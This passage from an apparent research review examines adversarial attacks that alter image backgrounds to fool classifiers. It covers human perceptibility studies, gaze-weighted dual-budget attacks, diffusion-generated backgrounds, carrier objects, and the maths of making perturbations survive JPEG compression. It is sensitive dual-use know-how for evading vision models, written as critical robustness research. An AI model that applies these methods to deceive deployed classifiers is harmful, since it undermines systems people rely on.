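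Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people did not perceive their entropy-based pictures as different from the originals. But in their own test, participants called an original and its altered version identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical, so some people could see some of the changes.

Two studies from 2025 use designs that make false alarms easier to measure. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 330 people judged pictures one at a time, each either clean or altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. *SCOOTER*, a general framework for such tests, has participants rate both real and attacked pictures on a five-point scale of how modified they look, and excludes anyone who fails at least two of six attention checks.

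None of these experiments compared the same faint noise on the object and on the background, so the argument that people overlook background noise in particular relies on general findings about gaze, attention and texture.

### Changes that people miss but respond to

A perturbation can also influence people who see nothing wrong with the picture. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for a fraction of a second and found that the alterations led to more classification mistakes. Sharif and colleagues point out that these perturbations were larger than is common in practice. The participants also had little time to examine the object, so the result is weak evidence about people who can look for as long as they like.

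Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. They did not mistake the picture for a cat, but a forced choice can reveal an influence too weak to change what people say they see.

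People may fail to notice some perturbations because they contain traces of real objects that other components obscure. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that people can recognise these features once nothing obscures them. It also finds that the features do more damage to classifiers than the rest of the perturbation, even when they cover a smaller area and have a smaller norm.

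"Imperceptible" should therefore mean only that people can't see the change under stated viewing conditions. The change can still influence their forced choices, but the effect is small, whereas the same kind of perturbation can completely change a classifier's label.

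## Can the background change visibly without raising suspicion?

The background can probably change visibly without raising suspicion, but researchers have rarely measured suspicion. In several experiments, large, visible background changes fooled a classifier while the main object stayed recognisable, but a picture with a recognisable object doesn't necessarily look genuine. In the *SCOOTER* study, people rated pictures as real or modified, and none of the six visible attacks tested produced pictures that passed as real.

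Allowing visible changes lets an attacker use larger perturbations, which matters most for targeted attacks. *IAP* notes that these often need larger perturbations, and that work aiming for complete invisibility has mostly been limited to untargeted attacks. Whether a large change looks suspicious depends partly on what is changed. As *SCOOTER* points out, a wall in the background looks natural in many colours, whereas the sky or a person does not, and some attacks choose which regions to recolour on this basis.

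### A small budget on the object and a large one around it

Tong and colleagues assume that visible noise is most suspicious where people look most. Their dual-perturbation attack therefore gives the foreground a small budget, ε_F, and the background a larger one, ε_B. Strong background noise could itself attract the eye, since people tend to look at regions that differ from their surroundings. To counter this, the attack also rewards perturbations that keep the predicted gaze on the foreground:

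maximise L(x + d, y) + λ · S(x + d), subject to ‖F ⊙ d‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖B ⊙ d‖ ≤ ε_B

F and B are the masks for the foreground and the background. The double bars stand for the size of the perturbation, measured by either its maximum change or its Euclidean norm. S is the foreground score, and λ is its weight.

The score comes from DeepGaze II, the network that also supplied the masks for two of the three datasets. It assigns each pixel i a share f(i) of the places where people are expected to look, and the shares add up to 1. The foreground score adds up the shares in the foreground:

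S(x) = Σ f(i), over all foreground pixels i

A score of 0.9 means that DeepGaze II expects 90 per cent of fixations to land on the foreground.

Ordinary PGD has only one budget, so Tong and colleagues adapted it. The attack starts from a random perturbation in each region and then repeats three steps:

1. Split the perturbation into a foreground part, F ⊙ d, and a background part, B ⊙ d.
2. Update each part. The attack computes the gradient of the whole objective, masks it for each region, moves each part by its own step size and pulls it back inside its own budget.
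3. Merge the parts by adding them, and use the sum to compute the next gradient.

When the limit is on the Euclidean norm, the attack scales down any part of the perturbation that exceeds its budget. If the budgets are 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background, and the parts have reached norms of 1.5 and 25, the attack leaves the foreground part alone and multiplies the background part by 0.8. The two regions share no pixels, so handling them separately gives the same result as enforcing both limits at once.

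### What the attack did to a hardened classifier

The main test used ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes such as bears, buses and zebras. The classifier was a ResNet-34 adversarially trained with PGD at a Euclidean norm of 2. An attack with a norm of up to 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background cut its accuracy to below 10 per cent, no better than guessing. A network trained on dual perturbations was much more robust.

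A background budget of 20 is large. The foreground usually covers 50 to 60 per cent of the picture. At 55 per cent, a 224 by 224 picture has about 82,800 values in the foreground and 67,700 in the background. Spread evenly, the budgets allow changes of

foreground: 2 / √82,800 ≈ 0.0070, or about 1.8 intensity levels

background: 20 / √67,700 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 intensity levels

In the earlier example, the visibility threshold was 3.0 levels for the wall and 14.1 for the gravel, so noise of this size should be visible on both.

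The whole perturbation can have a norm of up to √(2² + 20²) ≈ 20.1, about ten times that of the perturbations used to train the classifier, so the defence's failure is unsurprising. The result shows that a defence built for faint noise gives little protection when an attacker is allowed to make the background visibly noisy, but not that the background is an especially effective place for a perturbation of that size.

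When Tong and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and tested them on others, dual perturbations transferred up to 40 per cent better than ordinary PGD perturbations. But the PGD perturbations had a norm of only 2, so the dual perturbations may have transferred better only because they were larger. All the networks also started from the same ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, which makes transfer easier than between unrelated designs.

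The test set had only 100 pictures, ten per class. If a classifier labels 9 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 5 to 16 per cent. This uncertainty hardly matters when accuracy collapses to below 10 per cent, but it could hide smaller effects, such as a slight weakening of the attack as λ rises. Tong and colleagues found that moderate values of λ did not make the attack much less effective. This may be because S can never change by more than 1, whereas the loss in the snail example rose by almost 13.

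### Can a fixation model stand in for people?

After the attack, the foreground score was above 0.9 in most cases. It rose with λ, especially when the attacked classifier had been adversarially trained. DeepGaze II thus predicts that people would still look mainly at the foreground, despite the strong noise around it. No human observers took part, so this prediction is the paper's only quantitative evidence that the pictures are unsuspicious.

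The score is high partly because of how the masks were made. Foreground pixels are by definition the ones with the highest expected fixations, so even before the attack, the score must exceed the foreground's share of the picture. For example, a foreground that covers 55 per cent of the picture starts with a score above 0.55. The change in score caused by the attack is more informative than the score itself.

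The attack may also fool the fixation model, DeepGaze II. When λ is above zero, the attack follows the model's gradients to raise the score, so some of the increase could come from perturbations that change the model's prediction without changing where people look. DeepGaze II was also trained on ordinary photographs, and its predictions may be less reliable for backgrounds full of strong synthetic noise. An eye-tracking experiment with the altered pictures could show whether people look where the model predicts.

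Even a perfect prediction of gaze would not measure suspicion. Someone can keep looking at a bear and still notice coloured grain covering the forest behind it, or look straight at an odd poster on a wall and think nothing of it. Tong and colleagues use their photograph of bears to make the narrower point that the animals become more ambiguous when the same strong noise covers the foreground instead of the background. This supports using the background to preserve the picture's meaning, which is only part of avoiding suspicion.

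The researchers dropped the gaze term for the dataset with the smallest pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, because DeepGaze II needs pictures more than 35 pixels wide. The attacks on that dataset therefore have two budgets but no control over how conspicuous the background becomes.

The medical attack of Ghosh and colleagues includes a similar-looking term with a different purpose. The term is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's own attention to the diagnostic region and its attention to the altered background. If 70 per cent of the attention is on the diagnostic region and 30 per cent is on the background, the term is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If the attack reverses the shares, the term is −0.85. Minimising it makes the model depend more on the altered pixels, but doesn't affect where a doctor would look.

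### Redrawing the scene with an image generator

An attacker can replace the background with a new scene instead of adding noise to it. Malik and colleagues use a segmentation network to outline the object and a captioning network, BLIP-2, to describe the picture. Guided by the caption, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion then fills in everything outside the outline. The generator starts with a noisy latent, a compressed list of numbers, and removes the noise over 20 steps. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels.

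In the last stage, the attack uses ResNet-50's gradients to update both the latent and the caption's embedding 30 times. It doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so the main restraint is the generator's tendency to produce plausible pictures. The caption is only a weak restraint, because the attack also changes its meaning.

Malik and colleagues also generated backgrounds without an attack, so the effect of a new scene can be separated from that of the optimisation. The table shows the average accuracy of ResNet-50 and the six other networks from the transfer test. The last column is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses the responses of a neural network to compare a set of generated pictures with real photographs. Lower values mean a closer match.

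| Background | Average accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | – |
| Generated from the name of the class | 94.7% | 35.1 |
| Generated from the caption | 91.1% | 31.0 |
| Vivid colours (most damaging prompt) | 83.4% | 31.7 |
| Textures (most damaging prompt) | 81.6% | 45.1 |
| Optimised to fool ResNet-50 | 21.7% | 67.6 |

Losing the original context explains only a small part of the last drop. When the researchers masked the background, the seven classifiers still averaged 84.4 per cent. The optimised backgrounds must therefore also push the classifiers towards wrong labels.

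Larger and newer networks did better but still lost accuracy. DINOv2 is a family of transformers from 2023 that learned from pictures without labels. Among the versions with an added feature called registers, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 58.3 per cent in the smallest tested and from 99.0 to 84.5 per cent in the largest. The perturbations were not computed for these networks, so an attack that used their own gradients might lower their accuracy further.

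It is unclear whether the new scenes look genuine, because Malik and colleagues did not ask people to judge them. The FID suggests that the optimised backgrounds are less like real photographs than those generated from captions. Their score of 67.6 may be too high, since the researchers optimised backgrounds for only 1,000 pictures and FID tends to rise when the sample is small. FID is also a poor measure of how suspicious a background looks. Vivid red, green or blue backgrounds scored almost the same as backgrounds that matched the caption, although a person would probably find the vivid ones stranger.

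The choice of pictures also favours the method. Malik and colleagues kept only pictures with a clean outline and a clear distinction between object and background, and preferred objects that cover a large area. With small objects, the generator sometimes extended the object into the background, and some textured backgrounds camouflaged the object. Enlarging the mask by a few pixels reduced these problems, but they matter because fooling a model is less impressive if a person also struggles to find the object.

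A generated background might also contain an object that fits the wrong label. Malik and colleagues checked misclassified pictures for such objects and found that confusing patterns usually caused the errors. A test with EVA-CLIP supports this finding for the coloured backgrounds. When one version of the network matched pictures to plain class descriptions, its accuracy fell from 95.8 to 88.3 per cent, but it reached 93.0 per cent when the descriptions mentioned the colourful background.

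### Adding a second object

Jiang and colleagues add their carrier so that a targeted attack can alter something other than the main subject. For example, the attack might place a minivan behind the cat in a photograph, then alter the picture until ResNet-50 labels it "ambulance".

The carrier can be related to the target in three ways. It can be a similarly shaped object from another class, such as a brown horse when the target is "zebra". It can be a hybrid, such as a van painted yellow to resemble a school bus. Or it can be the target object itself.

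The researchers adapted an image generator called FLUX to each subject and tried three ways of combining the carrier with the attack. The composite method generates a background with the carrier and pastes the subject on top. A second method fills in the background around the subject and then attacks the finished picture. The joint method attacks the picture while filling in the background. In the first two methods, the attack starts from a complete picture, partly turns it back into noise by reversing the last 15 of the generator's 50 steps, and then rebuilds it, adjusting it at each step to make the target label more likely.

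### Why the carrier spares the subject

The size of that push does not depend on the size of the gradient. The attack divides the gradient g by its root-mean-square value over the whole latent, so a weak gradient and a strong one produce a push of the same total size. If g has n entries and the parts belonging to the subject, the carrier and the rest are g_S, g_C and g_R, the push on the subject has size

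λσ√n · ‖g_S‖ / √(‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖² + ‖g_R‖²)

Here λ is the guidance strength and σ is the noise level at that step. Adding a carrier increases the denominator without changing the numerator, so the subject gets a smaller share of a fixed total.

Suppose the gradient has a norm of 2 on the subject and 1 on the rest of the image. Without a carrier, the subject's share is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. Adding a carrier with a gradient of norm 2 lowers that share to 2/√9 ≈ 0.67, so the change to the subject is 25 per cent smaller. The dual-perturbation attack doesn't have this effect because it scales the gradient separately in each region.

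The calculation assumes that adding the carrier does not change the gradients on the subject or the rest of the picture, but the carrier comes with a new background, which can change both. The formula also describes a single step, and a smaller push at each step doesn't guarantee that the subject ends up better preserved. Lowering λ would also help preserve the subject, so a carrier is useful only if the attack still succeeds.

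Jiang and colleagues tested whether a carrier protects the subject by raising the guidance to ten times its normal strength. At that strength, the attack always succeeded, with or without a carrier. They compared the subject before and after the attack using DINOv3, a network whose similarity score is 1 for identical pictures. The score was 0.793 without a carrier, 0.935 with the composite method and 0.981 with the second method. This is good evidence that the carrier protects the subject, although both carriers in this test were the target object itself, which is presumably the easiest case.

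An attack that doesn't keep the target's features separate from the subject can damage the subject badly. *NatADiff* (2025) describes a generator attack that randomly alters the picture before the classifier evaluates it. The alterations weaken the effect of fine noise, so the generator has to add visible features of the target class. When Jiang and colleagues adapted the method to their subjects and used strong guidance, ResNet-50 gave the target label 98.8 per cent of the time, but a segmentation network found the subject in both the clean and the attacked picture in only 51 per cent of pairs. Some teapots had largely turned into ladybirds or rams. The adaptation often failed to draw the subject even without an attack, so the original method might do better.

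### Results with and without a carrier

The 20 subjects and 30 target classes give 600 pairs per condition. The white-box results are for ResNet-50, and the black-box results are averages over five other networks, including VGG-19 and the transformer Swin-B. The table leaves out the hybrids, which the generator often failed to draw as requested.

| Method | Carrier | Target in ResNet-50's top five before the attack | Target ranked first by ResNet-50 after it | Target in other networks' top five after it | Subject similarity |
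|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | None | – | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.953 |
| Composite | Another class | 1.8% | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.986 |
| Composite | Target class | 25.0% | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.985 |
| Fill in, then attack | Another class | 1.2% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.980 |
| Fill in, then attack | Target class | 46.3% | 99.7% | 52.1% | 0.981 |
| Joint | Another class | 1.0% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 0.996 |
| Joint | Target class | 46.7% | 74.2% | 55.1% | 0.996 |

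Using a carrier from another class adds little to the white-box success rate, which was already high. It mainly helps preserve the subject and slightly improves transfer. The joint method preserves the subject best, probably because it keeps restoring the original foreground, but with these carriers it usually fails to produce the target label.

Transfer rates are high with target carriers mostly because networks often recognise the target object in the background even without the attack. Averaged over the three methods, the other networks listed the target in 35.9 per cent of the clean pictures and 47.1 per cent of the attacked ones, a rise of about 11 percentage points. With carriers from another class, the figure rose from 1.3 to 5.1 per cent.

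This objection applies less to the white-box results. Jiang and colleagues recalculated them using only pictures for which the target was not in ResNet-50's top five before the attack. With the first two methods, the target entered the top five in at least 98.5 per cent of these pictures.

### How much of the attack is in the carrier?

The attack can change any part of the picture, so the whitening test is the best evidence of how much the carrier itself contributes. Painting the carrier white stopped 597 of 1,130 successful attacks, all made with the composite method. The share was similar for carriers from the target class (54.6 per cent) and from another class (51.0 per cent), so even a carrier that doesn't show the target often supplies evidence for it.

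The target's score fell in 98.3 per cent of the 1,163 pictures that Jiang and colleagues whitened, including those where the attack had failed. The score tended to fall more when they covered a larger part of the carrier.

A white rectangle is a strong alteration, and the test had no control in which an equal area of ordinary background was turned white. Some attacks may therefore have failed because of the rectangle rather than the loss of the carrier. Some attacks were also fragile before the whitening. In one picture of a dog, ResNet-50 ranked "ambulance" first with only 11.5 per cent confidence, and the whitening lowered this to 0.75 per cent.

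### What viewers were asked

Jiang and colleagues had three people judge each of the 5,400 pictures with carriers. The annotators chose the "most relevant option describing the primary subject" from four labels: the real subject, the target of the attack and two unrelated classes. They did not know which method had produced the picture or how the classifier had labelled it. The majority chose the real subject for 5,398 pictures (99.96 per cent). By the success rates above, about 1,100 of the pictures had failed to fool ResNet-50, but the result would be nearly perfect even without them.

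The study shows that people still identify a picture by its subject when a carrier is present. Nobody was asked whether the pictures seemed altered, so the study does not show that they looked genuine. People can recognise a cat even in front of a badly drawn minivan. The study also included no pictures without a carrier, so it cannot show whether carriers make the subject easier for people to recognise.

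*SCOOTER* comes closer to measuring suspicion. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones. They first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Six attacks failed to pass as real. Three of them changed colours, and the other three used the same general type of image generator as Malik and colleagues' attack.

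These attacks did not specifically target backgrounds, so a well-made new background might raise less suspicion. The participants had also just practised finding modified pictures, which probably made them unusually alert. And a picture can look modified without looking malicious, since people routinely apply filters to photos and blur the backgrounds. The study also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can interpret pictures, as a substitute for human judges, but it reliably detected only four of the six attacks.

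## What does JPEG compression do to a background perturbation?

JPEG compression usually removes faint, fine-grained noise from a smooth background, but broad, gradual changes can survive it. In textured areas, compression sometimes makes a change larger. Websites often compress uploaded pictures, as Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), so a perturbation may have to survive compression before it reaches a classifier. An attacker who alters the picture after compression, as in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), avoids this obstacle. Researchers have measured survival mainly with perturbations that cover the whole picture, so applying their results to backgrounds requires knowing how JPEG treats small blocks of pixels.

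### How JPEG stores a picture

A JPEG encoder usually works in five steps:

1. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr.
2. It replaces the colour values in each square of 2 by 2 pixels with their average. This is called chroma subsampling.
3. It subtracts 128 from each value and divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values. A block of colour values covers 16 by 16 pixels because of the subsampling.
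4. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns.
5. It divides the amount of each pattern by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number.

The DCT coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, each from 0 to 7, is

F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here f(x, y) is the value at position (x, y) in the block, C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. The DCT itself loses no information. The loss comes from the rounding, because the decoder can only multiply the stored whole number by the table entry Q:

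decoded F = Q · round(F / Q)

Any coefficient smaller than half its table entry therefore becomes zero. The decoder then reverses the DCT and the colour conversion.

The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) includes example tables. In the brightness table, the entry is 11 for the lowest horizontal frequency and 99 for the highest frequency in both directions, so JPEG stores fine detail much less precisely. Many programs scale these tables according to the quality setting q. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) gives the usual factor as 50/q below quality 50 and 2 − q/50 at quality 50 and above. Quality 50 leaves the tables unchanged, and quality 75 halves the entries, which according to ISO/IEC usually makes the decoded picture nearly indistinguishable from the original.

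Chroma subsampling can remove noise even before the rounding. If an attacker raises and lowers the blue values of neighbouring pixels by 4 levels in a checkerboard, Cb changes by plus or minus 2. Each 2 by 2 square has two increases and two decreases, so they cancel, leaving only a brightness change of about half a level. Compression would probably also remove much of the fine colour noise in attacks like that of Zhao and colleagues, which hide their changes in colour.

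### Faint noise on a plain wall

Suppose a block of plain wall, where every pixel has the value 128, will be compressed at JPEG quality 50. An attacker first changes each pixel's brightness by plus or minus 2 levels, in one of two patterns.

| | Checkerboard of single pixels | Left half brighter, right half darker |
|---|---|---|
| Closest frequency | Highest in both directions | Lowest horizontal |
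| Coefficient | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Table entry | 99 | 11 |
| Coefficient divided by entry | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Stored number | 0 | 1 |
| Decoded coefficient | 0 | 11 |
| Change left in the picture | None | A slope from +1.9 to −1.9 levels |

Both patterns also contain other frequencies, but their coefficients are smaller and all round to zero. The two perturbations have the same maximum change and the same Euclidean norm, but JPEG compression removes only one of them.

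Most noise would survive compression less well than the second pattern, which concentrates its effect on a frequency with a small table entry. If the signs were random, a typical coefficient would be about 2. The smallest entry in the brightness table is 10, so a coefficient must reach at least 5 to avoid being rounded to zero, and compression would remove almost all the noise. A real perturbation may survive better because the signs of a gradient aren't random.

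The outcome also depends on the quality setting. The checkerboard disappears at every quality up to 86. At quality 90, its table entry is 20, so the coefficient of 13.1 rounds up to 20 instead of down to zero. Compression then strengthens the pattern, so the pixels in the middle of the block change by almost 5 levels instead of 2. The left-right pattern survives down to a quality of about 20.

Patterns that survive compression are harder to hide on a wall. If the left-right pattern fills every block, it repeats every 8 pixels, or about 5 times per degree on the screen described earlier. This is close to the frequency the eye is most sensitive to, while the checkerboard is much finer.

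### How texture can enlarge a change

A textured block already has some nonzero coefficients. Suppose its coefficient at the highest frequency is 48. At quality 50, this rounds to zero, because 48 is less than half the quantization step of 99. The checkerboard raises the coefficient to 61.1, which rounds up to 99. Compression therefore increases the difference between the original and altered blocks in this coefficient from 13.1 to 99, and the brightness of the middle pixels then differs by up to 24 levels.

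Such jumps happen only when the original coefficient is just below a rounding boundary. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, a shift of 13.1 would cross one about 13 per cent of the time. Most blocks would lose the change, but the jumps in the others would be large enough to keep the average change at 13.1. In real photographs, the highest frequencies are usually weak even in textured areas, so most of these coefficients would still round to zero. Texture should help more at middle frequencies, where photographs contain more detail and the table entries are smaller.

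A perturbation on gravel or grass should therefore survive compression better than the same perturbation on a wall, a clear sky or a background that the camera has blurred. Texture also makes noise harder for people to see, which gives an attacker a second reason to prefer textured backgrounds. The prediction about compression follows from the arithmetic and is not an experimental result.

### Blocks that the mask cuts through

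The edge of a mask can fall inside a block, but JPEG rounds coefficients computed from the whole block. Compression can therefore spread a background change onto the object.

Suppose the left half of a block is background and the right half is object, both with a brightness of 128. The attacker raises the background half by 3 levels. The coefficient for the block's average rises to 12, which rounds to 16, and the lowest horizontal coefficient rises to 10.9, which rounds to 11. The other coefficients round to zero. After decoding, the eight columns of the block have changed by

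4, 4, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0

where the line marks the edge of the object. Two columns of the object have changed although the mask protected them. The perturbation was confined to the background when the attacker made it, but the difference between the two compressed pictures is not.

If a 112-pixel square box in a 224-by-224-pixel picture does not line up with the JPEG blocks, its edges pass through 56 of the 784 brightness blocks (7 per cent) and 14 per cent of the larger colour blocks. An irregular outline would usually cut through more. A researcher who wants to keep the object unchanged could restrict the mask to blocks that lie entirely in the background, though this would leave less area to perturb. Even then, a decoder that smooths colour between neighbouring blocks may change a few pixels at the edge of the object.

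### Early tests of compression after an attack

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether compression reverses whole-image FGSM perturbations. They attacked OverFeat, a convolutional network from 2013, on the ImageNet validation images and then compressed the perturbed images at quality 75. OverFeat labelled 58 per cent of the original images correctly.

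| Budget, in levels | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after attack and compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression recovered about 70 per cent of the lost accuracy at the smallest budget, but only about 16 per cent at the largest. The rounding rule can explain the difference. At quality 75, the quantization table's entry for the highest frequency is about 50, so rounding removes a checkerboard on a plain wall if its strength is 3 levels or less, but not if it is 4 or more.

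The researchers also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked picture. At a budget of 1 level, accuracy was only 7 per cent, lower than without compression. JPEG thus reverses small perturbations because of where and how it changes the pixels.

*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compares JPEG with JPEG2000, a later format that uses wavelets and does not need to divide the picture into blocks. It tests attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 pictures. With FGSM at 5 levels, accuracy was 22.1 per cent without compression, 47.5 per cent with the strongest JPEG compression and 63.4 per cent with the strongest JPEG2000 compression. But the JPEG2000 files were about half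 as large. When both formats distorted the attacked picture equally, as measured by PSNR, JPEG2000 did better in nine of 16 comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie. The advantage of JPEG2000 may therefore come mostly from stronger compression.

### Results depend on the network

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested JPEG on newer networks and at eight quality settings. The attack altered the whole picture with ten steps of iterated FGSM, and the images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy at a budget of 4 levels. Without compression, accuracy was 6.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/16. In the columns marked "JPEG included", the attacker computed the gradient through the compression as well as the network.

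| JPEG quality | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, JPEG included | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, JPEG included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 34.3% | 15.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| 75 | 96.1% | 23.5% | 25.3% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 25.8% | 61.3% | 9.1% |
| 25 | 99.1% | 28.9% | 89.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 29.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |

Ordinary compression at quality 75 almost completely reversed the attack on ResNet-50, but three quarters of the altered pictures still fooled the transformer. At quality 25 and a budget of 12 levels, ResNet-50 was still 97 per cent accurate, but the transformer was only 26 per cent accurate. This may be because the perturbations computed for the transformer contain more low frequencies, or because the transformer responds more strongly to what is left of them after compression, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

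Attacks that make the smallest change needed to alter the label were easier to reverse. After compression at quality 25, both networks correctly labelled more than 99 per cent of the pictures from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Such an attack leaves the margin only slightly below zero, so removing a small part of the perturbation can restore the right label. Li and Chen's background attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so it may be fragile for the same reason.

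Stronger compression does not always help, because it also removes detail that a network needs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks on programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' performance under attack, but stronger compression eventually harmed the detectors more than it helped.

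### Computing a perturbation through the rounding

An attacker who wants to allow for JPEG cannot simply add it to the gradient calculation. A tiny change in a coefficient usually leaves the rounded number the same, so the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Shin and Song replaced it with a smooth approximation:

r(z) = round(z) + (z − round(z))³

Here z is the coefficient divided by its table entry. The slope of r is about 0.05 for the checkerboard on the wall, where z is 0.13, and about 0.71 for the texture coefficient of 48, where z is 0.48. The gradient gives more weight to coefficients near a rounding boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the stored number.

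A perturbation computed for one JPEG quality setting often fails at others. Shin and Song therefore combined the gradients for no compression and for qualities 75, 50 and 25, giving more weight to the settings where the attack did worst. They tested a targeted iterated FGSM on ResNet-50, changing pixels across the whole picture by at most 7 levels. The table shows how often the network gave the target label.

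| Compression after the attack | JPEG ignored | Computed for quality 25 | Computed for all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Quality 75 | 9.6% | 3.3% | 90.5% |
| Quality 50 | 0.8% | 14.2% | 84.2% |
| Quality 25 | 0.1% | 64.5% | 69.1% |

The paper describes this as an improvement of up to 691 times, which is the ratio of a 69.1 per cent success rate to a 0.1 per cent one. The absolute rates are more informative, because 0.1 per cent is only about one picture in a thousand.

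The same method can be used with a mask. The attacker adds the masked perturbation, passes the picture through the approximate JPEG and then through the classifier, and computes the gradient of

L(JPEG(x + M ⊙ d), y)

with respect to d. The background has fewer coefficients to work with than the whole picture, so success rates would probably be lower than those in the table.

*DRIFT* (2026) offers some evidence about changes limited to one part of the image. It tested an adversarial patch against networks that control robots using camera images. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the patch succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. Including JPEG in the PGD calculation raised this to 28.7 per cent, which was still much lower than without compression.

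### Moving the change to frequencies that survive

Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, measured how much of each coefficient's size remains after compression. Quality 50 kept about 95 per cent for the block average and at least 80 per cent for the lowest frequencies, but only 15 to 20 per cent for the highest. Their perturbations are meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. They calculate the gradient through JPEG more simply than Shin and Song, by rounding normally but treating the slope of rounding as 1. Training starts at quality 95 and gradually includes settings down to 50.

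To measure how well a perturbation survives, they compare it with the difference between the compressed altered picture and the compressed original:

survival = √(cos(d, d′) · min(1, ‖d′‖ / ‖d‖)), where d′ = JPEG(x + d) − JPEG(x)

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and the ratio compares their Euclidean norms. For the left-right pattern on the wall, the cosine is 0.91 and the ratio is 0.69, so survival is 79 per cent. For the checkerboard, nothing is left, so survival is zero. Fardin and colleagues report that their method raised survival from about 35 to 91.3 per cent. But they tested only four photographs of faces, and high survival does not guarantee that a classifier gives the wrong label.

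Changes to the lowest frequencies survive compression best but are often easy to see, so middle frequencies may be a better compromise. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* (Sielmann, 2023), a master's thesis, describes an attack that changes the DCT coefficients directly. Sielmann found that changing middle frequencies often gave the highest success rate relative to the visible distortion, especially when the classifier's input was JPEG-compressed.

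Sielmann also describes an attack in which the attacker produces the JPEG file and chooses whether to round each coefficient up or down. The method gives higher scores to coefficients with a strong gradient and a small squared increase in rounding error. Rounding the texture coefficient of 48 up to 99 instead of down to zero increases the error by 3, because 48 is 51 away from 99 and 48 away from zero. Rounding the wall's coefficient of 13.1 up to 99 increases the error by about 73. With equal gradients, the texture coefficient would therefore score almost 600 times as high.

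### Survival of black-box attacks

Panebianco and colleagues tested whether black-box perturbations survive JPEG compression. They used four attacks to alter pictures of cats so that a ResNet would label them as dogs, with 150 pictures per attack and a budget of about 25 levels. They counted a perturbation as surviving if compression lowered the confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05.

| Attack | Survived | Confidence fell by less than 0.3 | Median fall in confidence |
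|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.15 |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.50 |

ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, blurs its estimate of the gradient before each update, and Square Attack changes whole squares of pixels. Panebianco and colleagues think these coarser patterns are the likely reason for the better results. The number of surviving pictures differs by only five between the two attacks, but confidence clearly fell less for ECLIPSE. Some of the 89 per cent of ECLIPSE's pictures that survived may still have stopped fooling the network, because ECLIPSE stops once the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, and even a fall of less than 0.3 could then change the label back.

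SimBA-DCT's perturbations survived compression least often even though they mainly change low frequencies, so being low-frequency is evidently not enough for a perturbation to survive. The change may be spread so thinly over the picture that few coefficients move by even half their entry in the quantization table.

These results provide little evidence about backgrounds in particular. ECLIPSE uses a heat map from another network to concentrate its changes on the regions that matter for the label, which would often include the cat. The other three attacks could change any pixel.

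### Removing detail instead of adding noise

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that removes detail from a picture instead of adding noise. The attack applies the DCT and rounds the coefficients as JPEG does, but it chooses the entries of the quantization table to fool the classifier. All entries start at 1, which removes almost no detail. The attack then follows the gradient to adjust them in whole steps, up to a fixed limit on the change.

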